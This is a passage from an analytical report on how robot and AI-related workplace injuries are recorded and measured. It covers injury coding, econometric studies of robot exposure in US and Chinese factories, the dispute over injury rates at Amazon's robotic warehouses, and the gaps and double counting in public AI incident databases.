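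It is therefore safer to read the 76% as the share of injuries that occurred around certain common factory jobs. The claims do not establish that collaborative robots cause three quarters of robot injuries, or that working beside them is more dangerous than working near a fenced robot.

Only 34 claims were in the other category, "autonomous." In one, an automated vehicle ran over the hand of a worker who was reaching under it for a safety switch. Neither label implies that the machine had a learned component.

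### Comparisons with other countries

Suresh and colleagues list seven studies of robot deaths and injuries since 1987, from the United States, Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Finland, but do not compare any foreign totals with Ohio's. The comparison would be difficult because each country has its own reporting threshold. In Germany, for instance, employers must report an accident to the insurer only if it leaves someone unfit for work for more than three days.

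Suppose robots injure 100 workers in Ohio and 100 in Germany, and 70 in each group recover within three days. Ohio's insurer could receive 100 claims, while Germany would count only the 30 longer-lasting injuries as reportable accidents. The injuries are identical, but comparing the two numbers could make German factories look about three times safer.

The circumstances of accidents are easier to compare than their number. Layne cites findings from Japan and Sweden, relayed by OSHA, that many robot injuries happen during maintenance, repair, testing, setup and programming. More than half of the US deaths also occurred during maintenance. South Korean police and newspapers describe similar circumstances in the deaths at Goseong, but a few well-known cases are not enough to tell how common the pattern is in South Korea.

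### New injury codes and slow surveillance

A dedicated code for robots would remove much of the need for keyword searches. Layne wrote in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering one. The new coding system, which applies to data from 2023 onwards, is only a partial solution.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics places the code "Autonomous or robotic system failure" in a group for safety controls and equipment. The group is part of a division for contributing factors, which the bureau designed partly to capture protective measures that did not work. A coder could still reasonably leave the code out when a robot arm moves as programmed and crushes a technician who has bypassed the safety gate. The bureau's summary of changes to the coding system does not list a separate code for a robot as the machine that caused the injury.

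Other changes should help more, such as the new codes for contact with machinery, which distinguish normal operation from maintenance and malfunction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment* describes a draft that added codes for drones and self-driving vehicles, so injuries involving them may be easier to find than those involving robot arms. But the bureau had no plans at that stage to record the worker's activity in its survey of nonfatal injuries, where most robot injuries would appear.

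Software that learns from past examples assigns many of the codes in that survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had to convert the software's training data to the new coding system for 2023. Robot failures are rare, and the older descriptions were not written with a code for them in mind, so the software might often miss them. The robot-injury figures could therefore suffer from the same shortage of examples that makes learned systems fail in factories.

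OSHA has for the first time applied standardized codes to employers' own descriptions of 2023 injuries, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025). Researchers could use the codes to narrow their search before reading individual cases.

These codes won't show a trend for years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats 2023 as a break in the series, so a change between 2022 and 2023 may come from the coding alone. The National Safety Council's *Occupational Profile* explains that detailed figures for nonfatal injuries now appear only every two years. The latest combine 2023 and 2024, so they provide a single starting point for comparison.

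The future of NIOSH's monitoring is uncertain. In April 2025 the US health department announced layoffs that covered most of the institute's staff, though it later reversed at least some of them. In August 2026 NIOSH's website still listed monitoring robot injuries among the tasks of its robotics centre, but that is weak evidence of how many people are doing the work. The Ohio study, published in March 2026 by a team of mostly NIOSH researchers, is better evidence that some of the work has continued.

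Even so, the published results stop at 2020 for the Ohio claims and 2017 for Layne's count of deaths. They therefore miss most of the recent growth in camera-guided arms and warehouse robots, and any rise in accidents that began after 2020.

### No record of the learned component

None of the three studies identifies injuries involving a learned component. Their categories, such as stationary or mobile robot, would not distinguish a robot arm with a learned vision model from one that repeats fixed movements.

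The Ohio search included "machine vision", "lidar" and "obstacle detect", but not "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". It used these terms only to find possible robot claims. A match would not show whether a learned model interpreted the camera image, because machine vision can also run on fixed rules.

The model erred in the first of the three packing-cell injuries imagined earlier, worked correctly in the second and was switched off in the third. On a claim form, a supervisor might write "struck by box from robot" for the first and "struck by robot arm" for the other two. Nobody could tell from those descriptions what part the model played in any of the injuries.

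Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number to injury reports. That would help investigators find out what the machine was capable of, but a factory can fit the same arm with a simple program or a learned vision system. To identify AI failures, a report would also need to include the software version, whether the learned component was running, and what it had detected just before the injury. The machine's logs may contain much of this information, if someone saves them before the line restarts.

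## Whether workplaces with more robots have fewer injuries

Counts of robot accidents leave out both the injuries that robots prevent and the harm they cause indirectly. If a worker strains a wrist because a robot delivers goods faster, the injury will probably be recorded as repetitive strain, with no mention of the robot.

Economists avoid both problems by comparing total injury rates in workplaces or regions that have more robots with rates in those that have fewer. Total rates reflect both the hazards robots remove and the hazards they add. But they don't show individual accidents, and researchers have to separate the effect of robots from other differences between the places they compare.

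US employers calculate their injury rate as N × 200,000 / H, where N is the number of injuries in a year and H is the total hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the result is injuries per 100 full-time workers. N can include all recordable injuries, meaning those that require time off, a change of duties, or medical treatment beyond first aid. It can also include only injuries that lead to time off or a change of duties, or only those that lead to time off. This choice matters a great deal in the dispute about Amazon's warehouses.

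### US factories, 2005 to 2011

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) analysed 445,562 annual injury reports that OSHA had collected from about 80,000 US employers a year, mostly in hazardous industries. The reports did not include how many robots each workplace had, so the researchers estimated robot exposure for each commuting zone, which is roughly a local labour market.

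The researchers calculated each area's exposure to robots by multiplying each industry's share of local jobs in 1990 by its national number of robots per 1,000 workers, then adding up the results. Suppose carmakers employed 20% of workers in one area and 2% in another. If the industry adds 10 robots per 1,000 workers nationally, exposure rises by 2 robots per 1,000 workers in the first area and by 0.2 in the second. The researchers then tested whether injury rates fell more where exposure rose more.

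A simple comparison of this kind could mislead, because an industry might buy robots and improve its machine guards in the same good years. Gihleb and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts robot numbers but should have no other connection with injuries. Their instrument combined the number of robots in the same industries in nine European countries with those industries' shares of local jobs in 1970. A US safety campaign, for example, would not affect how many robots European factories bought. The researchers used the instrument to predict US exposure to robots, then related injuries only to the predicted part.

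The study found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, reduced recordable injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.8), which is 16% of the average rate of 7.1. In manufacturing alone, the reduction was 1.75 injuries per 100 workers, or 28%. There was no significant effect in other sectors.

Exposure rose by 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, much less than one standard deviation. That increase implies 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers, about 5% of the average rate. Gihleb and colleagues estimate that this saved about $1.7 billion a year. Their estimate is too high because they applied the reduction to all 153.5 million people who worked in 2011, although manufacturing provided 58% of their injury reports and a far smaller share of US jobs.

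Several checks support a causal effect. Changes in injury rates between 1996 and 2001 were unrelated to the later growth in robots, so the areas that gained robots were not already becoming safer faster. The result also held when the researchers followed the same workplaces over time, left out the electronics industry or accounted for competition from Chinese imports.

The instrument would still give misleading estimates if other safer technology, such as better-enclosed presses, spread through the same industries in Europe and the United States. Accounting for yearly changes specific to each industry should remove most of that problem, and doing so barely altered the result. But the comparison is then between plants in the same industry, such as two food plants in different areas, which have the same national robot figure and differ only in the other industries around them. The plant in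 the area with more robots may well have more robots itself, but the data don't show whether it does. A real reduction in injuries seems likely, though its size is less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

Robots did not detectably reduce the most serious injuries, those that led to time off. The estimate was a statistically insignificant increase of 0.13 per 100 workers, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 6%. The benefit came from fewer injuries that led to lighter duties or only to medical treatment. Robots may have taken over strenuous, repetitive tasks while rarer and more violent accidents continued. Poor reporting of time off could also hide an effect.

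An injury rate can fall because the most dangerous jobs disappear, even if the remaining jobs become no safer. Gihleb and colleagues found that greater exposure to robots made people about 6% less likely to work in very physically demanding occupations. It also increased drug- and alcohol-related deaths by about 10%, possibly because of job loss and insecurity, and workplace injury rates don't include those deaths.

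In Germany, where studies found no overall loss of jobs to robots, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues found a 5% reduction in disability and no significant effect on mental health. An earlier version of their paper (2020) also reported a 25% lower risk of accidents at work, but the German survey included questions about accidents only until 1999.

### Chinese cities, 2013 to 2019

Luo, Tang and colleagues found that robots led to large reductions in serious accidents in China (*How robots have improved worker safety in China*, VoxDev, 2025). They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. China's stock of industrial robots grew from about 127,000 to 757,000 over the study period. One extra robot per 1,000 workers reduced accidents by 0.254 and deaths by 0.035 per 1,000 residents. The accident figures cover only events involving severe injuries, deaths or losses above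 1 million yuan.

Luo and colleagues credit robots with a 68.5% reduction in accidents and a 71% reduction in deaths. The death rate fell by only 51%, so the 71% is probably the robots' share of that fall. That is still a very large share for one technology, since regulation and enforcement can also change in six years. Official accident numbers also depend on what employers and local authorities report.

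A household survey that did not rely on those reports also linked robots to fewer injuries. Between 2009 and 2015, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots reduced a person's chance of a work injury by 2.25 percentage points. Older and less educated workers benefited most, and occupations unrelated to factories saw no significant effect, which is consistent with robots taking over dangerous factory tasks. Job losses explained less than 2% of the reduction in accidents or deaths.

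Serious injuries fell in China but not measurably in the United States. Chinese factories may have had more severe hazards left to remove. The injury categories also differ. A sprained back that keeps someone at home for a day counts as time off in the US data but would not count as a serious accident in the Chinese data.

### The dispute over Amazon's warehouses

Amazon bought the robotics company Kiva in 2012 and began using its robots to carry shelves to workers. According to Anway, employees at Amazon warehouses without robots often walk 10 to 20 miles a day, while employees at those with robots stand at a station and take items off the shelves or put items on them.

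Amazon says its robots make warehouse work safer. *Amazon's robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), by the investigative outlet Reveal, challenged that claim with internal records from more than 150 warehouses. Among sites that ship small and medium-sized items, serious injuries were over 50% more common at those with robots. *Primed for Pain* (2021), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labour unions, found a similar gap in the data Amazon sends to OSHA. In 2019, robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, compared with 5.1 at other sites.

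The academic study *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) linked robots to 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones, using records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Amazon's own comparison for 2022 is more favourable, with recordable injuries 15% lower at robotic sites and injuries with time off 18% lower, according to a company statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *Interesting Factoid about Money and Injury Reduction Payoff of Robots at Amazon* (2023).

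The table also includes a 2021 comparison by the SOC, described in Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Shows Injury Rate at Amazon Warehouses is Up From 2020* (2022).

| Source of the comparison | Period | Injuries counted | Rate at robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | Time off or lighter duties | Over 50% higher |
| SOC | 2019 | Time off or lighter duties | 54% higher |
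| SOC | 2020 | All recordable | 14% higher |
| SOC | 2021 | Time off or lighter duties | 28% higher |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | Time off | 40% lower |
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | No time off | 77% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable | 15% lower |
| Amazon | 2022 | Time off | 18% lower |

### How robots can look both safer and more dangerous

The conflict comes partly from different definitions of a serious injury. If a sprain puts a worker on lighter duties without time off, Reveal and the SOC count it as serious, while Burtch and colleagues count it as non-severe. A site could therefore have fewer severe injuries by Burtch and colleagues' definition but more serious injuries by the one Reveal and the SOC use.

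But definitions cannot explain the whole difference. In 2019 Amazon's warehouses had 7.8 injuries per 100 workers, of which 5.1 led to time off and 2.7 to lighter duties. If robots reduced injuries with time off by 40% and raised those with lighter duties by 77% at a site with those rates, the total would be 3.1 + 4.8, or still about 7.8. These changes would produce the SOC's 54% gap only if injuries with lighter duties were about four times as common as injuries with time off at sites without robots. Across the company, they were about half as common.

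The remaining difference probably comes from which sites the studies compared and how they adjusted for other differences between sites. Reveal and the SOC took simple averages, though restricting them to sites that handle similar goods made the comparison fairer. Robotic sites may still have been busier or had more new staff. According to one internal report, each robotic site in one region had 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers before the 2019 Prime Day sale.

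Following one site over time avoids some of these problems. Anway cites Reveal's finding that serious injuries at a warehouse in Tracy, California, nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. But Amazon says it began recording injuries more thoroughly in 2016, within that period, so better records could explain part of the increase.

Amazon also introduced temporary light duty, which moved injured workers who could not do their normal jobs to tasks such as tagging photos. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023), the share of serious injuries that led to time off fell from 80% in 2018 to 44% in 2020 and 26% in 2022. Light duty can help workers, who keep their regular pay, but it also reduces the number of injuries counted in the most severe category without preventing any.

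The programme could distort the academic result if robotic sites adopted it sooner or more fully than other sites. Their injuries with time off would fall and their other injuries would rise, as Burtch and colleagues found, even if workers got hurt in the same ways as before. Amazon's safety director for robotic warehouses promoted the programme in an August 2019 email, which makes this difference in adoption plausible but does not establish when each site adopted it. A shift between categories would not affect Reveal's result, because Reveal added the two together.

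The quoted statement about Amazon's 2022 figures does not define "non-robotics sites", which may include delivery stations, where workers prepare packages for drivers. The SOC has found higher injury rates at delivery stations than at the large warehouses that fill orders. Suppose warehouses with robots have 6 injuries per 100 workers, warehouses without robots have 5, and delivery stations, which have no robots, have 9. If half the employees at sites without robots work in delivery stations, the average for those sites is 7. The injury rate at sites with robots is then 14% lower than that average, even though it is higher than the rate at similar warehouses without robots.

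Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reports that Amazon disputed Reveal's classification of serious injuries and said that the generous recovery time it allows had inflated the numbers. Amazon also argues that other companies under-report injuries, which may be a fair objection to comparisons with competitors but does little to explain a gap between two groups of Amazon's own warehouses.

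### Work pace as a cause of injury

The robots brought shelves so quickly that Amazon expected workers to pick faster. According to Reveal, workers who had picked about 100 items an hour now had to pick as many as 400. Walking between shelves had been tiring, but it had also given their arms and backs a break from repeated reaching and bending. Among workers who picked or put away items at robotic sites in 2018, 74% of injuries came from ergonomic problems such as repetition and bending.

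Software enforces the pace of work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, describes a tracking system that uses handheld scanners, cameras and screens to constantly display each person's performance. Workers who fall short of the required rate can face discipline or dismissal.

When robots speed up work, it also matters whether injuries are measured per hour or per item. If robots double the number of items a person handles each hour and injuries per hour rise by 54%, injuries per item fall by 23%. A company could truthfully report fewer injuries per parcel while each worker's risk during a shift rises. Injuries per hour are the more relevant measure for workers.

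From March to October 2020, during the pandemic, Amazon suspended discipline for missing productivity targets. Recordable injuries at its warehouses fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020, when the gap between robotic and other sites was only 14%. This supports the SOC's view that work pace drives many of the injuries, although the pandemic also changed staffing, orders and the layout of work. The 14% gap is not directly comparable with the 54% gap for 2019, because the 2020 figure covers all recordable injuries and the 2019 figure covers only serious ones.

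The gap in serious injuries was still only 28% in 2021, after the targets had returned. If strict targets were the only cause, the gap should have widened again to about its earlier size. Amazon had revised its targets, which may have kept the gap smaller, but other differences between the sites could also have changed.

Serious injury rates in 2019 were highest in the weeks of Prime Day and Cyber Monday, according to Reveal. Overtime and the number of inexperienced staff also increase in those weeks, so the peaks alone do not separate the effect of pace from these other factors. Burtch and colleagues therefore compared sprains and strains with cuts, fractures and bruises, in busy and ordinary periods, at robotic and traditional sites. Sprains and strains rose more at robotic sites when demand was high. New staff would probably have more cuts and bruises too, so this pattern points more specifically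 to repeated, hurried movements.

Workers' accounts are consistent with both sides of the academic result. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* describes an analysis of thousands of online posts. Employees at robotic sites called the work less physically exhausting but reported far more repetition and, in some cases, targets two to three times higher.

The harm therefore depends partly on how managers organise work around the robots. Reveal found internal reports that rotating people between jobs had reduced injuries at robotic warehouses, but half of the pilot sites stopped the rotation during Prime week in 2019.

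### The Senate findings and newer figures

In December 2024 the US Senate's labour committee, under Bernie Sanders, published the results of an 18-month investigation. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025), the committee found that Amazon had commissioned internal studies of why injuries fell in 2020. The study team recommended easing production pressure, but managers rejected most of its proposals because they did not want to reduce speed. These findings strengthen the case that pace causes injuries, but do not show how much of the pressure comes from robots.

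Amazon said the Senate committee had relied on a "debunked" internal analysis called Soteria to support a false narrative, according to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024). The company also pointed to a Washington State judge's decision to throw out regulators' citations over injury risks at its warehouses.

The committee also criticised Amazon for comparing its warehouses of all sizes with an industry average for sites with at least 1,000 employees, which tend to have higher injury rates. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Amazon stood by its method. The SOC calculates that Amazon accounted for 79% of employment at warehouses of that size in 2024, so the average largely reflected Amazon's own injury rates.

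According to the SOC, Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2024, while other companies' warehouses had 3.0. These rates do not separate robotic sites from traditional ones, because Amazon has warehouses of both kinds and its competitors may use robots too.

Amazon reports that recordable injuries at its US warehouses fell by 16% in 2025, while the rate of injuries with time off did not change. Over six years, recordable injuries fell by 39% and injuries with time off by 79%. The 79% drop is a poor measure of how much safer the work became, because more injured workers were put on light duty. According to the SOC, injuries with time off across Amazon's US logistics sites fell from 5.5 per 100 workers in 2018 to 1.2 in 2024, but injuries that led to light duty rose from 1.4 to 4.5. The combined rate fell by only about 18%.

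Neither the SOC's 2024 figures nor Amazon's 2025 figures separate robotic sites from others, so it is unclear whether the gap Reveal found still exists.

### What carries over to learned systems

Most of this evidence concerns older machines. The industrial robots in the US factory study were mainly preprogrammed, and Kiva robots carry shelves but do not need to recognise or grip the goods on them. The Chinese data run to 2019 but do not distinguish robots with learned components from other robots. Few if any published studies seem to compare injury rates before and after workplaces adopt AI.

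The benefit of removing a dangerous task should carry over fairly well to robots that use learned models. A worker who no longer lifts heavy boxes avoids the strain whether the robot follows a fixed program or a learned model. Similarly, removing the driver from a mine truck prevents back injuries in the cab. Learned systems could extend this benefit to tasks that were too varied for older robots. Amazon says its newer robots Robin and Cardinal sort, lift and place packages, which could remove some of the repetitive work that Kiva robots left to people. Amazon's recordable injury rate fell as it introduced such machines, but this is weak evidence for their effect because many other things changed too.

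Work pace is also likely to remain a problem wherever people work at a machine's pace. A robot arm that grips most items correctly might leave staff with only the heavy, awkward or fragile ones. Software that sets targets can speed up work even where there are no robots, and any resulting injuries would raise the total injury rate even though the software never malfunctioned.

Findings about the risk from the machines' own errors apply least to robots that use AI. A preprogrammed arm behind a fence and a mobile robot that has to recognise people can fail in very different ways, so a lower injury rate around the arm is weak evidence about the risk from the mobile robot. As with the mine trucks, a new hazard could also be missed in a total, since 100 fewer strains and five more crushed hands would count as 95 fewer injuries.

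A company could test how robots that use machine learning affect its overall injury rate by introducing them at its sites in random order. If 20 sites had the robots, 20 were still waiting for them, and each site had 1,000 workers, an annual rate of 6 injuries per 100 workers would mean about 1,200 injuries a year in each group. Chance alone would seldom make the groups differ by more than about 8%, although real variation between sites would make the test less precise. Researchers would also need to record work targets and types of injury, and they would need far more sites to detect a change in deaths.

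## AI incident databases and what they leave out

Most injury records don't show whether a machine-learning component was involved. AI incident databases collect events that somebody has already connected with AI, but they rely mainly on news reports, which cover few factory injuries.

### Four collections

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs under an existing one. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors send in articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically.

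The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, about 62% of the total. If he took a year off, the number of new incidents recorded could fall sharply even if AI caused harm just as often.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. The OECD's software takes the groups, about 1,000 a day, that are tagged with concepts such as machine learning or self-driving cars. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and harm labels from three articles. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with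 the most similar summaries, and a language model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019 and that accepts submissions from the public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which requires a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or could cause harm. Back injuries that develop over months would fit this definition poorly.

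The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language-model tool run by Arcola AI to sort them by cause, type of harm and severity. MIT says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, though according to the AI Incident Database, the tool still misclassifies some incidents. Because both use the same reports, a trend in the tracker does not independently confirm the same trend in the database.

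| Collection | Run by | How entries get in | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Public submissions, human editors | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | OECD | News reports, classified by language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| AIAAIC | Independent project | Public submissions, human editors | Roughly 1,400 incidents beyond those in the AI Incident Database |
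| MIT tracker | MIT, with Arcola AI | Machine labels on the AI Incident Database's reports | Same incidents as the AI Incident Database |

The AIAAIC figure is an estimate from a merged dataset. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor for January 2016 to early September 2026. They removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents, of which the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 and the OECD monitor alone supplied 6,129.

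### Double counting and undercounting

In June 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, fatally crushed a young contractor who was helping to install it. AI Incident Database's *Robot kills worker at German Volkswagen plant* gathers 27 news reports of the death. An annotator's note in the entry reads "no AI linked to the robot" and adds that Volkswagen blamed human error, but the machine-generated labels on the same page list AI as the main cause. The entry's main date is also wrong. It is July 15, 2014, nearly a year before the accident, although another field has June 29, 2015. A count of deaths caused by AI that relied on the main date and the machine-generated labels would include a death with no known AI involvement and put it in the wrong year.

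The database can also undercount events. If a later event has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, the editors treat it as a "variant" and don't list it separately. If one model of warehouse robot broke fifty workers' feet in the same way, the database might show a single incident. That would be enough to warn a buyer about the robot, but not to judge how often such injuries happen.

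The OECD monitor, by contrast, tends to count the same event more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so it may record later coverage as a new entry. Much coverage does come later. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date in the databases was a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where they knew both dates.

Two reports of the same incident can become separate entries, even if they appear only a day apart. In May 2025, a video from a Chinese factory showed a robot hanging from a crane and flailing near workers. *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a "rogue" machine "attempting to free itself". The next day the monitor added *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks* (2025), apparently about the same robot, which attributes the movements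 to improper tuning. The second entry is labeled "Physical (injury)", although its explanation mentions only a risk to workers.

Duplicates and general articles can make up most of a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed the duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

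### How a factory injury gets lost

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The dropped carton in the packing cell is a useful test because the model did err, and we can suppose that the carton broke the worker's foot.

Software failures are easier to miss than an injury such as a broken foot at a plant. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

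The case would most likely go unrecorded as an AI failure because nobody would trace it to the model. A supervisor sees that a gripper has dropped a carton, which a worn suction cup or low air pressure would explain just as well as a model error. To identify the model as the cause, someone has to find the camera image and compare it with the grip point. If a mechanic changes the suction cup and the next thousand cartons arrive safely, nobody has much reason to do that.

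An injury form that reads "struck by falling box" will probably be kept, but it doesn't help an AI incident database. The useful records are the camera image and the model's output, and a controller that overwrites its logs every few days may have deleted both before anyone asks for them.

Somebody outside the company then has to learn what happened. An insurer would receive a claim, and OSHA would receive a report if the worker was promptly admitted to hospital, but neither routinely asks whether machine learning was involved. The company also has a reason to stay quiet. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that an honest written account of harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 incidents in their securities filings.

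Suppose a local newspaper does report the injury, under a headline about a falling box. The OECD's software retrieves only events tagged with AI concepts, so it would probably miss the article. The AI Incident Database would include the case only if a contributor read the story and suspected that a vision model was involved. If the case reached either database, it should pass the last filter, scope, because a person was hurt and an AI system helped cause the injury.

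The losses at each stage of reporting multiply. In an example with invented percentages, plants detect every injury caused by an AI model but attribute only 10% to the model, keep usable records of half of those, and disclose 5% of the recorded cases. If a database captures half of the disclosed cases, it will contain only one in 800 of the injuries (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5). If companies began to disclose 10% instead of 5%, the number of entries would double with no change in the number of injuries.

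The OECD's AI incident database does include an injury at Tesla's factory in Texas. In 2021, a robot there pinned an engineer against a surface and drew blood from his back and arm before another worker pressed an emergency stop, according to a report by The Information that Fortune (2023) summarised. The OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) describes the robot as "likely AI-enabled or automated", which could apply to almost any robot.

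According to the OECD entry, somebody had mistakenly left the robot active during maintenance. That suggests a lockout failure like the one at Goseong rather than a model error. The entry also repeats a claim that Tesla concealed the event, although Fortune mentions an injury report that Tesla sent to the county. The injury was probably included in the database more because Tesla is famous than because of any evidence that AI was involved. The carton injury, which AI did cause, would probably not have been included.

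### Which events the databases favour

Besides acute, dramatic and English-language events, Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favour novel events that obviously involve AI, and cases in which consumers are hurt and complain publicly. Slow or widely spread harm is much less likely to appear. One example is strains among warehouse workers who have to keep up with robots, since no single day's events are newsworthy.

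News interest in a technology also fades. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that robots and self-driving cars were among the database's most prominent topics from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars then kept growing, while coverage of robot incidents fell significantly, which the analysis attributes to a shift in journalists' focus. TIME reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Robot injuries now compete with all these topics for news coverage, so a decline in robot entries is very weak evidence of fewer robot accidents.

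Language and location also affect what the databases cover. *AI impact on workers* (2025), from the privacy software company Surfshark, counted OECD entries from January to September 2025 that listed workers as affected. The United States had 225, China 49 and South Korea 22. Most of these entries concerned jobs or copyright, so the totals can't be used to compare the countries' factories. But China has far more industrial robots than the United States and only about a fifth as many worker cases in the database, so the database probably doesn't cover Chinese factories well.

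Consumers can also document a failure more easily than workers can. Someone who gets a shocking reply from a chatbot can post a screenshot within minutes. A packer working alongside a robot has no copy of the image it misread, and may fear being fired for talking to a journalist.

### How workers appear in two trackers

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, used data available on August 1, 2024 to examine how well the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database represent risks to workers. Ledford found 600 US entries since January 2023 in the OECD monitor that listed workers in the field for affected groups, with 6,744 associated news reports.

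Many of the worker entries were predictions or warnings about harms that had not happened. The OECD monitor marked 35% of them as future threats, compared with 25% of all entries. The share was higher in the categories most relevant to warehouse and factory accidents, at 53% for robots, sensors and computer hardware and 50% for logistics, wholesale and retail. The OECD has since changed its method and now labels potential harms as hazards, so these percentages may not apply to the current monitor.

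The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling", "workplace" and "worker death". The search matched 126 incidents. Ledford read the reports and judged that 57 of these incidents, or 8% of the database, showed AI affecting people's work.

Some search terms were much more useful than others. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were, perhaps because the word also appears in stories about lawsuits. Ledford also defined labour broadly, including performers whose voice or likeness had been copied. The 57 incidents therefore measure how often AI affects work in any way, and only some involve injuries.

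### How many entries involve injured workers

Neither database publishes a total for physical harm to workers, so any estimate depends on the search used. A web search for "robot crushed worker factory" finds four deaths in the AI Incident Database: one at Volkswagen, one at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong in 2023, and two at car-parts factories in India. The database's *Manufacturing Robot Failure Caused Factory Worker's Death in India* attributes one of the Indian deaths to a "sensor snag".

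The four deaths make up 0.3% of the 1,460 incidents. This is a minimum, because the search words would miss most nonfatal injuries and accidents in mines or warehouses. But four may be too high a count of deaths from AI failures, because AI's role in the deaths at Volkswagen and Goseong is in doubt.

Ledford's results allow a looser estimate. If 8% of the database still concerned labour, there would be about 115 such incidents today. Most would not involve injuries. Of the 186 keyword matches in reports on labour incidents, "worker death" accounted for only 30, and the Volkswagen death alone has 27 reports. A reasonable guess is that between 10 and 40 entries, or about 1% to 3% of the database, involve physical harm to a worker.

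Surfshark filtered the OECD monitor by "Workers" and found more than 700 entries among over 3,200 incidents and hazards in the first nine months of 2025. It reports that 72% were labeled as economic or property harm. Three of the cases with the most coverage were a copyright lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, a silent album by musicians protesting changes to copyright law, and planned job cuts at Amazon.

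That leaves about 200 worker entries without the economic label, or 6% of all entries. An entry can have several labels, so some injuries may be among the 500 worker entries with the economic label. But many of the 200 probably concern stress, surveillance or violated rights, so 200 seems a generous estimate for physical harm.

The number of separate accidents must be lower still. OECD's *AI-Driven Work Management Causes Harm to Workers* (2026) is labelled as involving injury and death, but appears to summarise a general article about algorithmic management and content moderation, not an accident. If cleaning the worker entries reduced them by the same proportion as the chatbot entries that Mengesha and colleagues cleaned, 200 worker entries would leave about eight events. The real figure is probably higher, because suicides that lead to lawsuits attract more repeated coverage than most factory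 injuries.

Either way, the number is very small for a worldwide monitor. Ohio's state insurer alone accepted an average of 54 robot-related claims a year, though most were minor and few if any involved AI.

### Shares of attention

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) analyses the OECD's own incident entries. It sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some shares increased, some declined and others rose intermittently.

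A category's share of database entries can fall even as the harm it causes grows. Suppose factory robots account for 10 of 200 entries one year and 20 of 1,000 the next. Their share drops from 5% to 2%, although the number of robot entries has doubled. The analysis therefore shows which AI problems the media covered more or less than others, but it can't show whether any of them became safer or more dangerous.

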